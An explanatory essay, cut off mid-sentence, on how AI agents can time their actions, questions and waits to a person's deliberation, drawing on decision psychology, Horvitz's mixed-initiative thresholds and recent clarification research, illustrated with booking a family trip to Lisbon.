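# Designing AI agents that pace their actions to human deliberation

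## What does it mean for an agent to keep a person's pace?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps on someone's behalf, using tools such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment service. It can often finish in minutes a task that the person needs days to decide on. Its designers therefore have to choose when it should act, when it should ask the person and when it should wait.

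A parent asks an agent to arrange a week in Lisbon in July for a family of four. The agent could compare flights, pick an apartment, pay for both and forward the confirmations in about two minutes. But the parent is still unsure of the dates. One child may have a football camp in the second week, and the grandmother may want to come along, but nobody has phoned her yet. If the agent books immediately, the family will have four tickets for a week it hasn't chosen.

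Booking.com's agent Lola, a product of roughly this kind, can book trips, restaurants and concert tickets, according to Dent's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026). However, Stoltz's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (2026) reports that United Airlines has banned agents from booking flights for customers.

The parent is the agent's principal, meaning the person for whom it acts. (Anthropic uses the word more widely in the constitution for its Claude models, counting itself and the businesses that deploy Claude as principals alongside users.) Deliberation is how the principal works out what they want or what to decide, for example by looking at prices, phoning the grandmother or sleeping on it. The agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until the task is done or the agent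 needs human input. A pass through that loop may take seconds, while the parent may have to wait until the grandmother is home to call her.

An agent can ask its principal for approval or for clarification. An approval prompt asks the person to allow or refuse one proposed action before it happens, such as buying four tickets for €1,140. A clarification question asks for a missing goal, preference or detail, such as which week in July the tickets should be for. The two are easy to confuse because the person needs to have chosen a week before they can sensibly approve the purchase. A parent can tap "approve" and authorise the payment without having settled the dates.

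In a November 2026 demonstration, four companies, including Mastercard and the booking platform Travelport, completed a live purchase in which an agent searched for a flight, booked it, paid and obtained the ticket. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the user approved the exact booking and price before payment. Mastercard's system ties that approval to the transaction, blocks the payment if the two don't match, and requires a new approval for any later purchase. An approval prompt like this protects the parent from paying for something they never approved, but not from approving the wrong week.

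Someone must eventually choose a definite date, because airlines sell seats on particular days and an agent can't book "sometime in July." Andrew Jordan, Travelport's chief technology officer, told Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, that an agent asked for New York "can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close." The open questions are when to settle on the date and what the agent does until then.

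### Five things the agent can do next

At any moment in the Lisbon task the agent has five choices:

- Act: book the flights now, on its best guess about the week.
- Ask: send the parent a clarification question or an approval prompt at once.
- Wait: leave the booking alone until the parent answers or something else changes, such as the camp publishing its schedule.
- Batch: hold the question about dates back and send it this evening, together with the ones about luggage and bedrooms.
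- Slow down: keep working but spread the steps out, with a search today, a shortlist tomorrow and a booking on Thursday, so that the parent can follow and object.

An agent can choose whether to wait for the person separately for each part of a task. For example, it can search for flights while it waits for the person to approve the payment, and it probably should.

Most tests of agents cover only the first two. In *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel planning, the agent at each step either acts in a simulated environment or sends the user a message. *Trip+* (2026), another travel-planning benchmark, lets the agent produce an itinerary, ask for clarification, or report, with evidence, that no solution exists. Neither lets the agent wait. Waiting would be pointless in ACCORD because a language model plays the user and replies on the next step, and episodes are limited to 50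 actions and 20 turns of dialogue rather than by time. These tests can show whether an agent asks for the right thing, but they measure almost nothing about its pace.

The other choices have been studied less, and the little evidence there is suggests that each has a drawback. *Relic* (2026), on organisations made up of many agents, compared two interfaces in four paired walkthroughs. The clearer interface was easier to follow, yet in some sessions work still moved on while the person was deliberating, though four walkthroughs are thin evidence for how often this happens. *Relic* calls this a "temporal mismatch" and distinguishes it from difficulty understanding what the agents are doing, which better displays can ease without fixing the mismatch. Pausing everything has a clear trade-off. It gives the person control, but if every consequential decision needs a pause, the whole organisation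 runs at the speed of one human operator.

People may also misread a deliberate delay. *Hear You in Silence* (2026) varied the timing of a chatbot's replies in supportive conversations. Slower, context-aware timing made the chatbot seem more human and the conversation smoother overall. But some participants took the delay for a fault or a weak model, even though a status bar showed that the chatbot was "thinking" or "reflecting". One suspected that the label was an excuse for loading problems. The benefit may not carry over to agents, since a person waiting for plane tickets is in a different mood from one seeking comfort. People would plausibly still be suspicious, though, because to the person waiting, an agent that is pausing on purpose looks much like one that has crashed.

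### Speed and pace

None of these choices concerns how fast the agent works. Suppose two agents each need two minutes of work to arrange the Lisbon trip. One does all of it, including the booking, on Monday morning. The other searches for ninety seconds on Monday, sends three options, and takes thirty seconds to book on Thursday, after the phone call. Both agents do each step equally fast, and doubling the speed of either would save a minute without helping anyone decide.

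*Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speed from pace for agents that write software. It defines speed as output per unit of time and pace as how that speed is distributed over time. "Deliberate pacing" means adjusting on purpose when and how the agents' work proceeds, so that people get a real opportunity to oversee it. A team might pause an agent before it implements a consequential decision, hold back later work until someone has finished a review, or change when the agent presents intermediate results. Reichel and colleagues accept that developers can often watch the work as it happens, or review it afterwards, without delaying anything, and they don't recommend slowness for its own sake.

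They argue that a person oversees a decision only if they have enough information to understand it and can still influence it. As an agent works, the person can learn more about a decision but has less influence over it. Suppose an agent picks a software library for a project and goes straight on to write the components and tests that rely on it. A developer asked to review the finished work can judge the library well, but the request comes too late because several parts now depend on the library and changing it may mean substantial rework. If the agent had asked at the outset, the developer could have changed the decision easily, but might not have known enough to have a view, and the question would have interrupted useful work.

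The Lisbon trip follows the same pattern. If the agent asks "which week?" on Monday morning, before any search, the parent doesn't know what the weeks cost or whether the grandmother is coming. After the agent has paid for flights and an apartment, the parent can see what the trip looks like but can do little to change it. In between, when the agent has shown three priced options and paid for nothing, the parent has both the information and the power to use it. There may be no such moment. If the cheap fare expires tonight and the grandmother is away until Friday, the agent has to give up either some of the parent's information or some of the parent's power to use it.

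Advice to raise everything at the start is therefore not enough, because that is often when the principal knows least about their own preferences. Claude's constitution gives similar advice, but for doubts about whether to do a task at all. It compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have concerns about rather than stop partway through, because half-finished actions can do more harm than finished ones.

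Reichel and colleagues propose a research agenda and report no experiment. They base it on a review of 20 sources, eight academic and twelve from outside academic publishing, which they found partly with search phrases such as "slow programming movement". Such searches mostly find people who already favour slowing down, though a couple of the sources defend fast development where a market demands it. To test the idea, they would need to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before consequential decisions and review after the fact, which they list as future work. The paper also covers only software teams, not personal tasks such as planning a family holiday. Its two conditions for oversight hold up as reasoning, but it provides no evidence that pausing agents improves results.

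According to the review, most of the sources assume that developers write the code themselves, and so have time to reflect while they write. When an agent writes the code, that time for reflection is no longer built into the work. The same applies to booking a holiday. A parent who spends an evening comparing flights may notice that a Thursday departure would be easier on the children. If an agent compares the flights, the parent loses that chance to notice unless the designer provides another one.

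### Three reasons why the person lags behind

Keeping a person's pace is complicated because a principal can lag behind an agent for reasons other than slowness. They may have a preference they haven't stated, may not have formed one yet, or may have formed one they will later revise. What works in one of these cases can be useless in another, so each calls for a different response.

Sometimes a person has a firm preference but hasn't stated it, as when the parent has always wanted a direct flight and forgot to mention it. The agent can fix this in seconds by asking a clarification question. Waiting wouldn't help, because the parent isn't working anything out. Agents handle this case fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models that *ACCORD* covers, scored 0.80 out of 1 on satisfying firm but unstated preferences in shopping and 0.88 in travel.

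Asking about an unformed preference is different, because the person has no answer yet. *ACCORD* gives the example of a traveller who realises that they need checked luggage only when the agent shows a fare that includes it. On such preferences, the same model scored 0.23 in shopping and 0.65 in travel. The travel score is weaker evidence of a difficulty with unformed preferences than it looks, since the model scored about as low, 0.61, on preferences that no available option could satisfy. The simulated user was also instructed to deflect general questions about unformed preferences, so simply asking fails partly by design.

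A small study with real people provides similar evidence. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 participants about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer or say that they needed examples or an explanation first, and every participant needed help with at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation, though any non-empty answer counted as a preference. So the agent should show the parent something concrete before it expects an answer, and then it may have to wait. Both the benchmark and the sweater study assume that people will have a preference once they have the right information. But the Lisbon dates depend on a phone call that the parent has to make, however many fares the agent lists.

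A preference can also change after the person has stated it. On Monday the parent confidently says "the second week", and on Wednesday the football camp confirms that same week. The agent's question got a clear answer, but the answer didn't stay valid. Asking again on Monday would have brought the same reply. Saracay and colleagues leave this case out of their model, in which a preference stays fixed once formed, and they acknowledge that real people may be less stable.

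While the travel dates might still change, an agent should prefer reversible actions, meaning ones it can undo with little loss, and should stay open to new instructions as it works. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) states the principle that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility." Repeating a flight search takes little effort, but cancelling a booked ticket may incur a fee that no replanning can recover. Agents in 2025 could only partly work this way. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users added a requirement partway through web tasks, and the best of six models completed about 55% of them. The test was also lenient in one respect, because the users never really changed their minds and their later messages only completed or corrected a fixed original request.

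An agent may not be able to tell which case it faces, and current developer guidance helps only partly. In the Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) wants its models to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Anthropic separates gaps that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference that only the user can settle. Neither distinction covers a question that only the user can settle but can't settle yet. The parent's reply may show which case it is. "Direct, obviously" settles the question, "what are the options?" is a request for a shortlist, and "the second week, unless the camp moves" is a reason to pay a little more for a refundable fare.

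## How do people work out what they want, and how long does it take?

When the parent asks to see some options before naming a week, they may still be forming a preference as they read, a process psychologists call preference construction. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) traces the idea partly to experiments in which people gave systematically different answers to two questions that should have had the same answer. If people were reporting a preference they already had, the form of the question wouldn't change their answers.

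### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The original experiments used gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. One pair was a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 for the safe bet and $3.94 for the long shot.

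The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. They felt as strongly about the choices they went on to contradict as about the ones they stuck to, so they weren't just indifferent between the bets.

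Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use one method to price a bet and another to choose between two bets. To price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the risk of losing, but not far enough. The long shot starts at $16 and the safe bet at $4, so the long shot ends up with the higher price. When people choose between the two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. One participant explained that the long shot's value "changed because it wasn't being compared with something."

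Inconsistent answers like these can cost a person money. In an interview transcript, Lichtenstein and Slovic record a student who chose a safe bet over a long shot three times, but ended up pricing the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then have neither bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could start again. The researchers interviewed eleven people who had contradicted themselves in a version of the experiment with real payouts. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about this trick. Two refused to change their answers.

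The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 players staked their own money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). Players chose the safe bet over an attractive long shot 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they priced the long shot higher. Nobody played with chips worth more than 25 cents, so the experiment can't rule out that people are more consistent when a lot of money is involved.

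The same parent might therefore give conflicting answers to "how much extra would you pay to be near the beach?" and "which of these two apartments do you want?" If the agent needs a choice, asking for one is probably better than calculating it from the prices the parent gives.

### Preferences that last as long as the decision

People's preferences can also shift while they are making up their minds. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as a private office or a short commute, and then to choose between two imaginary offers. One offer had better pay and more vacation, and the other had the office and the commute. By the time the students chose, they rated the good points of the job they were choosing as better than before and its bad points as less serious, while their ratings of the other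 job's features had moved the opposite way.

A week later, the students' ratings were back where they had started. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift disappeared within 15 minutes. The importance students gave to each feature recovered less completely. For the drawbacks of the chosen job, it fell from 5.7 to 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8, and was still only 4.75 a week later. In the follow-up, students also learned that both companies had moved out of state, so neither job was still available. Someone who has to live with a choice might keep the new ratings for longer.

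An agent that remembers its user could easily mistake a temporary preference for a lasting one. Suppose a parent picks an apartment by the sea and says the beach matters more than anything. That may be true only while they are deciding, so the agent shouldn't assume it still holds when planning an autumn trip to Vienna.

### Thinking until there is enough evidence

The most common models of how long a choice takes treat it as a build-up of evidence. Suppose the parent is choosing between the first and second weeks of July. They think of one consideration after another: the camp might clash, the flights are cheaper, the grandmother dislikes the heat. Each thought pushes a running total towards one week or the other, and the parent chooses when the total reaches a threshold. The simplest version, the drift-diffusion model, is:

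x(t + 1) = x(t) + v + e(t)

Here x(t) is the running total after t steps, starting at zero. The drift, v, is the average push per step towards the better option. The random noise, e(t), comes partly from attention wandering between considerations. The person picks the better option if the total reaches +a before −a, and the worse one if it reaches −a first.

With a low threshold, a few stray thoughts can determine the choice. Raising the threshold gives the noise more time to cancel out, so choices are slower and more accurate. The table shows results from the standard formulas for a drift of 0.1 per step and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The last column assumes a long series of choices with a gap of 50 steps after each one.

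| Threshold (a) | Chance of picking the better option | Average steps per choice | Correct choices per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 23 | 10 |
| 10 | 88% | 76 | 7 |
| 20 | 98% | 193 | 4 |

Accuracy gets more and more expensive. Going from 73% to 88% takes 53 extra steps, while going from 88% to 98% takes another 117.

The meaning of accuracy is less clear when the choice is a matter of taste. Bhatia and Mullett (2016), in *The dynamics of deferred decision*, call it "a notoriously complex and controversial concept" for such choices. For the parent, accuracy could mean picking the week they would still want after more thought.

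*Performance-gated deliberation* (Puelma Touzel, Cisek and Lajoie, 2022) treats the choice of when to stop thinking as a balance between two losses. Deciding at time t gives up r_max − r(t), where r_max is the best possible reward and r(t) is the reward the person can expect by deciding then. This loss shrinks as they learn more. Thinking until time t gives up ρt, where ρ is what they could gain per unit of time by doing something else. The best time to stop is when the sum of the two losses is lowest. After that, more thinking improves the expected reward by less than the person could gain by spending the time on something else.

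Suppose the parent's first hour of comparing weeks improves the trip by an amount worth €40 to them, the second hour by €15 and the third by €5. If they value an hour at €10, they should stop after two hours. On a busy day, when an hour is worth €20 to them, they should stop after one. So a quick answer may mean only that the agent asked at a busy time.

Few people could do this calculation in their heads. As a shortcut, Puelma Touzel and colleagues propose stopping once the cost of thinking reaches the cost of deciding now. In a guessing game, this rule matched the behaviour of two monkeys better than exact optimisation did.

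People often think for longer than would earn them the most. In laboratory tasks with many short choices in a row, people earn the most by maximising correct answers per unit of time. In the table, someone who waits until they are 98% accurate earns less than half as much as someone who settles for 73%. *When to choose* (Masís, Melnikoff and colleagues, 2023) reports that people systematically take too long by this standard, most of all when the choice is very hard and extra thought helps least.

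Researchers used to explain this slowness by saying that people dislike errors or misjudge the time between choices. Either explanation implies that people would stop taking extra time once a choice is nearly impossible to get right, but they don't. Masís and colleagues suggest that people also want information for its own sake. In their simulations, a decision-maker who valued information was slower at first but learned faster and earned more in total. That result depends partly on their assumption that longer thought speeds up learning.

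I wouldn't conclude from this that the parent needs hurrying.

The studies measure earnings per minute over many quick choices, whereas the parent is choosing one holiday and has to live with it.

### Putting the choice off

When an agent sends a question, the parent can put the phone down and leave the choice for later. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, argued that people do this more often when each option is better in some way. In their experiments, people who saw two such options were more likely to put off the choice than people who saw a single option, or two options where one was plainly better. This is odd if people simply pick whatever they value most, since a second option doesn't make the first any worse.

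However, forty later replications of these and similar experiments, with 26,703 participants in total, cast doubt on whether creating a conflict reliably makes people put off deciding. A designer therefore can't count on getting a faster answer by showing the parent one option instead of three.

Bhatia and Mullett accounted for deferral by adding a time limit to the evidence model. A person chooses if the evidence reaches the threshold before the limit, and otherwise defers. They showed 58 people 100 pairs of popular films twice. In one round people had to choose a film from each pair, and in the other they could skip. People skipped 23% of the pairs when they could. When they had to choose, they took an average of 2.58 seconds on the pairs they skipped in the other round and 1.87 seconds on the rest. They also skipped more often when they liked neither film much, or liked both about equally.

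In Bhatia and Mullett's study, slower choices were more likely to end in deferral. People may have decided that they had spent long enough, but Bhatia and Mullett point out that their model would also describe people who get distracted at random moments. Berger (2016), in *People more likely to defer making decisions the longer they wait*, overstates the result by reporting that a choice will probably never happen if it takes more than 3.5 seconds. That figure matches the median of the average time limits that the model estimated for individual participants, and those limits varied widely. Bhatia told Berger that people would spend longer on buying a car.

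People also put off choices because they matter. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* found in seven experiments that people defer important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when deferring costs money and brings no material benefit. The effect didn't depend on conflict between the options, but it disappeared when one option was clearly best. A parent who answers questions about luggage at once but takes three days to answer one about dates may care more about the dates.

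A deadline can get people to choose, but perhaps not to settle what they prefer. *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* reports five studies in which time pressure made people less likely to put off choosing when the options conflicted strongly, but not when they conflicted little. If a fare expires tonight, the parent may pick a week without being any surer about it.

Delay may also change what people choose. *Delay, doubt, and decision* (2010) found that people induced to delay became less likely to pick the option that most people would pick. The proposed explanation is that people take their own delay as a sign of doubt. If that is right, an agent that keeps suggesting more time could create doubts that the parent didn't have, but a handful of experiments is weak evidence.

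### Does it help to think about something else?

Unconscious thought theory suggests that delay can improve complex choices. The psychologists Ap Dijksterhuis and Loran Nordgren proposed in 2006 that people make these choices better after a period of distraction than after conscious thought. They argued that people can consciously consider only a few facts at a time but can unconsciously weigh many.

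In a typical experiment, participants read about four cars or apartments, one of which has the most good features. Some then think about the choice for a few minutes, while others solve anagrams or do another distracting task. In one study with cars, people given four facts about each car chose better after thinking, but those given twelve chose better after distraction. Similarly, in a survey of shoppers, those who had thought less before buying at IKEA, which was used to represent complex purchases, were more satisfied a few weeks later. But the shoppers decided for themselves how much to think, so we can't tell from the survey whether thinking less made them happier.

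In 2015, Nieuwenstein and colleagues tried to replicate the effect with 399 participants and found no advantage for distraction. They also combined the earlier studies and found that the positive results came only from small studies, which are more likely to produce a large effect by chance. An earlier review of the combined evidence had also found no support for the theory.

A designer therefore has no good reason to pause an agent for a few minutes in the hope that the parent's unconscious will sort out the dates. These experiments don't test a wait of several days, during which the parent might learn something new. (Whether it helps to make people wait is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

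### Decisions that take days

Researchers know much less about decisions that last for days. The film choices took about two seconds each, and even the casino games took only one to four hours. Simon and colleagues followed up after a week, but they measured what remained of a preference after a decision, not how people reached the decision. It would be a mistake to scale up a time limit estimated from choices between film posters to decisions about a family holiday.

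One problem is that work, sleep and other people account for most of the delay before a reply. If the parent answers on Thursday a question that the agent sent on Monday, they may have thought about it for only ten minutes in total. In the laboratory, by contrast, response time is a fair measure of how long a choice took, because the participant looks at the screen until they respond.

New information also arrives over days, which the simple model describes badly because it assumes that the drift stays the same while the person gradually finds out which option it favours. When the camp publishes its schedule, the better week may change. Until then, the parent might think for hours without getting closer to an answer, and after the announcement they might decide in a second.

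A longer deadline gives people more time to decide, but also more time to put the decision aside and forget about it. There is little evidence about which effect is stronger.

### What a slow reply can mean

A slow reply might mean that the parent is torn between two weeks, doesn't like any of the options, hasn't seen the message or is thinking carefully about something important. An agent can infer little about the reason from the delay alone. Even in the film experiment, people took only 0.7 seconds longer on average over the pairs they would skip than over the rest. That is about half a standard deviation, so the response times for the two groups overlapped considerably. Bhatia and Mullett also knew that their participants were at the screen, whereas an agent usually doesn't know whether the user is.

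A calculation with invented numbers shows how little an agent learns from silence. Suppose the agent initially puts the chance that the parent is torn between two weeks at 10%. A torn parent leaves the message unanswered for three hours 80% of the time, and any other parent does so 60% of the time, usually because they are at work. After three hours of silence, the chance that the parent is torn rises only to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.54), or about 13%.

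The agent can learn more by comparing the delay with the parent's usual habits. A three-hour delay means little if the parent never checks messages at work, but it may mean something if they answered the last six questions within a minute. A parent who has answered two other messages in the meantime is probably not absent. If they have opened the shortlist four times and looked at the same two weeks each time, they are probably torn between them, and a short note on how those weeks differ would help more than a reminder.

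## When should an agent act, ask or hold back?

Suppose the agent has read the parent's messages and the family calendar, and estimates a 70% chance that the parent wants the second week of July. Whether it should book depends on how bad a wrong booking would be and how much the parent would mind being asked.

Researchers were working on this choice long before language models. In the late 1990s, some wanted software agents to take over whole tasks, while others wanted better menus and buttons so that people stayed in control. Hearst, Allen and colleagues looked for common ground in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), where either the person or the computer can take the next step and each contributes what it does best when that is most useful. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) showed how a system could calculate when to take that step.

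### Four outcomes and a threshold

Horvitz considers a person who either has a particular goal or doesn't, and a system that either acts on it or doesn't. That makes four outcomes, and each gets a utility between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the person. For the Lisbon trip, the goal is to have these flights booked now, for the second week. The utilities here are invented:

| | Parent wants the booking | Parent doesn't want it |
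|---|---|---|
| Agent books | 1 | 0 |
| Agent holds back | 0.4 | 1 |

Missing a wanted booking scores 0.4 because the parent can still book later, perhaps at a higher fare.

Let p be the probability that the parent wants the booking, given everything the agent has seen. The expected utilities are:

EU(book) = p × u(book, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(book, unwanted)

EU(hold back) = p × u(hold back, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(hold back, unwanted)

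With the numbers above, booking is worth p and holding back is worth 1 − 0.6p. Booking gets better as p rises and holding back gets worse, so the two are equal at one probability, which Horvitz calls p*. Setting the two expected utilities equal gives:

p* = H / (H + M)

H is the harm of an unwanted booking, u(hold back, unwanted) − u(book, unwanted), which is 1 here. M is the loss from missing a wanted one, u(book, wanted) − u(hold back, wanted), which is 0.6. The threshold p* is H / (H + M) = 1 / 1.6 = 0.625, so an agent that is 70% sure the user wants the booking should book.

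The agent would then buy the wrong tickets three times in ten. Buying is the better choice only because the agent's one alternative is to do nothing.

### Adding a question

Suppose the agent can also ask. If the parent wants the booking, asking scores 0.85, a little less than booking at once, because the parent has to reply. If they don't, asking scores 0.8, because the agent has bothered them about something they didn't want. The expected utility of asking is 0.85p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 + 0.05p. This hardly changes with p, so asking is attractive when the agent is unsure.

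There are now two thresholds:

- Asking beats holding back when 0.8 + 0.05p > 1 − 0.6p, so when p is above 0.2 / 0.65, or 0.31.
- Booking beats asking when p > 0.8 + 0.05p, so when p is above 0.8 / 0.95, or 0.84.

The agent that is 70% sure should now ask. The thresholds move with the circumstances, as the next table shows.

| Situation | Change in utilities | Agent asks when p is between |
|---|---|---|
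| Original example | None | 0.31 and 0.84 |
| Parent is busy | Asking about an unwanted booking falls from 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.47 and 0.80 |
| Fare is refundable for a fee | An unwanted booking rises from 0 to 0.7 | 0.31 and 0.40 |
| Fare may expire before the parent replies | Missing a wanted booking falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and asking about one from 0.85 to 0.6 | 0.29 and 0.67 |

If the utility of asking is low enough, the agent should never ask. When asking has a utility of 0.7 for a wanted booking and 0.5 for an unwanted one, both thresholds meet at 0.625. If either utility is any lower, asking is never the best choice.

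With the busy parent, the agent stays quiet more often when it is unsure, which the parent would probably welcome, but it also buys tickets on weaker evidence, at 80% instead of 84%. A busy person might well want it to require stronger evidence. The calculation also covers only what the agent can learn from a question, whereas an approval prompt also gets the parent's permission to spend their money. A designer could reasonably require that permission for every payment, however sure the agent is.

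Horvitz lists twelve principles for mixed-initiative systems, and several of them would improve these utilities. If a person can dismiss the system with one gesture, a wrong guess does less harm. If the details are uncertain, the system can do less but do it correctly. For example, an agent that can't tell which day the parent means can show fares for the whole week. Other principles are that people should be able to start the service themselves and refine its results by hand, and that the system should learn from what they do.

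### How LookOut handled time

Horvitz tried these ideas in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or make an appointment. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for them to correct. It came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

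Even a correct guess can come too early, since someone who has just opened a long email wants to read it before a calendar covers the screen. So Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling help themselves. They took longer over longer messages, but not in proportion to the length. One user's data fitted an S-shaped curve, with waits of up to about ten seconds for messages of up to about 2,500 characters. LookOut used a default timing model from these studies to decide how long to wait before offering help. It could also learn a user's timing by fitting a series of straight lines to their past waits, or use a fixed delay that the user chose.

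LookOut also limited how long a question stayed on the screen. If the user didn't answer, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The length of the wait depended on its estimate of the probability that the user wanted help, and it stayed longer if its microphone picked up a "hmmm" or an "uh". It was an early example of software that gave people more time when they seemed to be thinking.

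However, LookOut's curve describes reading time. The parent can read a message about flights in ten seconds and still need until Thursday to choose a week. The data came from only a few people, and Horvitz reports no test of whether better timing made users accept more offers. LookOut could also disappear safely because the user could always open the calendar by hand, but if an agent drops a question about an expiring fare, the parent may lose the fare.

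Later systems have used delay in similar ways. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 90 systems that help people explore data through charts and classified 207 agents, counting the human users as agents. An agent in this catalogue can act at once, after a fixed time, after a time it calculates from some measure, or only when another agent has acknowledged the action. LookOut did all four at one time or another. The catalogue has no category for offers that lapse, or for questions that an agent saves up and asks together.

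Stähle and colleagues also found no system in which the human user could tell the software whether they were available. They suggest a simple switch for turning suggestions off. For the Lisbon agent, a switch like that would show whether 0.8 or 0.6 is the better figure for an unwanted question, which it otherwise has to guess. These were research systems for data analysis, though, so the survey says little about how common such switches are in commercial assistants. (Several agents asking the same person at once is a further problem.)

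### Pricing a question by its answer

Horvitz treats the utility of asking as a number that somebody supplies. An agent built on a language model can estimate it instead, by predicting the possible answers and working out what it would do after each one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a rule from the decision theory of the 1960s:

Value of a question = expected utility of the best action after the answer − expected utility of the best action now

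The agent asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden of asking it. It then recalculates, and acts when no remaining question is worth asking.

In the Lisbon example, suppose p is 0.5. Without asking, the agent's best action is to hold back, which is worth 0.7. If the parent's answer is reliable, asking lets the agent do the right thing either way, which is worth 1. Asking therefore adds 0.3, which is more than the 0.15 penalty for asking, so the agent should ask. If p is 0.9, booking at once is already worth 0.9, so asking would add only 0.1 and the agent should book.

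Dong and colleagues have the language model assign probabilities to what the user might want, predict how a user with each preference would answer a question, and revise the probabilities after each imagined answer. The questions are multiple-choice or yes-or-no to keep this manageable.

In one test, an agent saw five of a user's flight choices and had to pick the best of three new flights for that user. With GPT-4.1, the method earned an average reward of 0.36 after an average of 1.49 questions. Asking four questions every time earned the same reward, and asking none earned 0.17.

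The method also asks more questions when more is at stake. Dong and colleagues compared two guessing games in which each question deducted 0.05 points. A correct medical diagnosis was worth 10 points and a correctly guessed animal was worth 1. In one medical case, a rule that stops at 90% confidence would have stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent asked four more and changed its answer. In one animal game, the agent stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence and guessed correctly, while the confidence rule would have needed seventeen questions.

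Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply a similar rule to the inputs an agent provides when it uses a tool. A flight-booking tool might need a date, a cabin class and a number of passengers. If the user hasn't specified an input, the agent treats each allowed value as equally likely. It scores a question by how much the answer should raise its chance of getting every input right, minus a penalty for each time it has already asked about the same input.

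With GPT-4o as the underlying model, this agent asked 1.39 questions per task on ambiguous requests. A standard agent that could ask at any point asked 2.68, and one that also had the tool descriptions in its prompt asked 2.56. The new agent got 60% of its tool calls completely right, compared with 43% for the standard agent and 56% for the one with tool descriptions. It still asked 1.08 questions on average when the request already contained everything it needed.

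But maximizing the chance of a correct form can lead the agent to ask the less important question first. Suppose it doesn't know which of two weeks or which of three cabin classes the parent wants. It has a one in six chance of guessing both correctly. An answer about the cabin raises this to one in two, while an answer about the week raises it only to one in three. The agent would therefore ask about the cabin first, even though the wrong week would ruin the trip and the wrong cabin would be a minor annoyance. The approach of Dong and colleagues avoids this because it scores outcomes by how much they matter to the user.

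### Acting and being open to correction

An agent can also find out what someone wants by acting and seeing whether they object. If it sends the parent a draft itinerary for the second week, the parent can reply "no, the first", and the agent learns as much as it would have by asking.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that accounts for possible corrections when choosing whether to ask or act. It calculates the value of asking as the expected result of acting after the answer, minus the user's effort in reading the question and replying. It calculates the value of acting as the expected result of the action, plus what the agent could gain from a second attempt after a correction, minus the effort of making that correction. REVOIR therefore asks less when corrections take little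 effort. The refundable fare similarly lowers Horvitz's threshold for booking from 84% confidence to 40%.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions. Using a small Llama model, they compared a version where the first answer was final with one where a simulated user could correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. In a simulated kitchen, where the agent had to cook to a user's unstated tastes, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples from other users. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

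Two other methods value a question by how much uncertainty it removes. With GPT-5.4-mini and no chance of correction, they came close to REVOIR in accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Some uncertainty doesn't matter, because the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. For instance, the agent needn't ask whether the parent prefers an aisle seat if the only cheap flight assigns seats at random.

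More reasoning time alone didn't have the same benefit. At all but the lowest reasoning settings, an ordinary GPT-5.4-mini agent asked very few questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think it spent the extra effort on writing a better answer rather than on considering whether it had understood the request.

### Where the numbers come from

All of these rules need good probabilities. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, study an agent that offers unrequested help to people who are coding, writing or going about daily life. It makes an offer only if the probability that the person will accept is at least:

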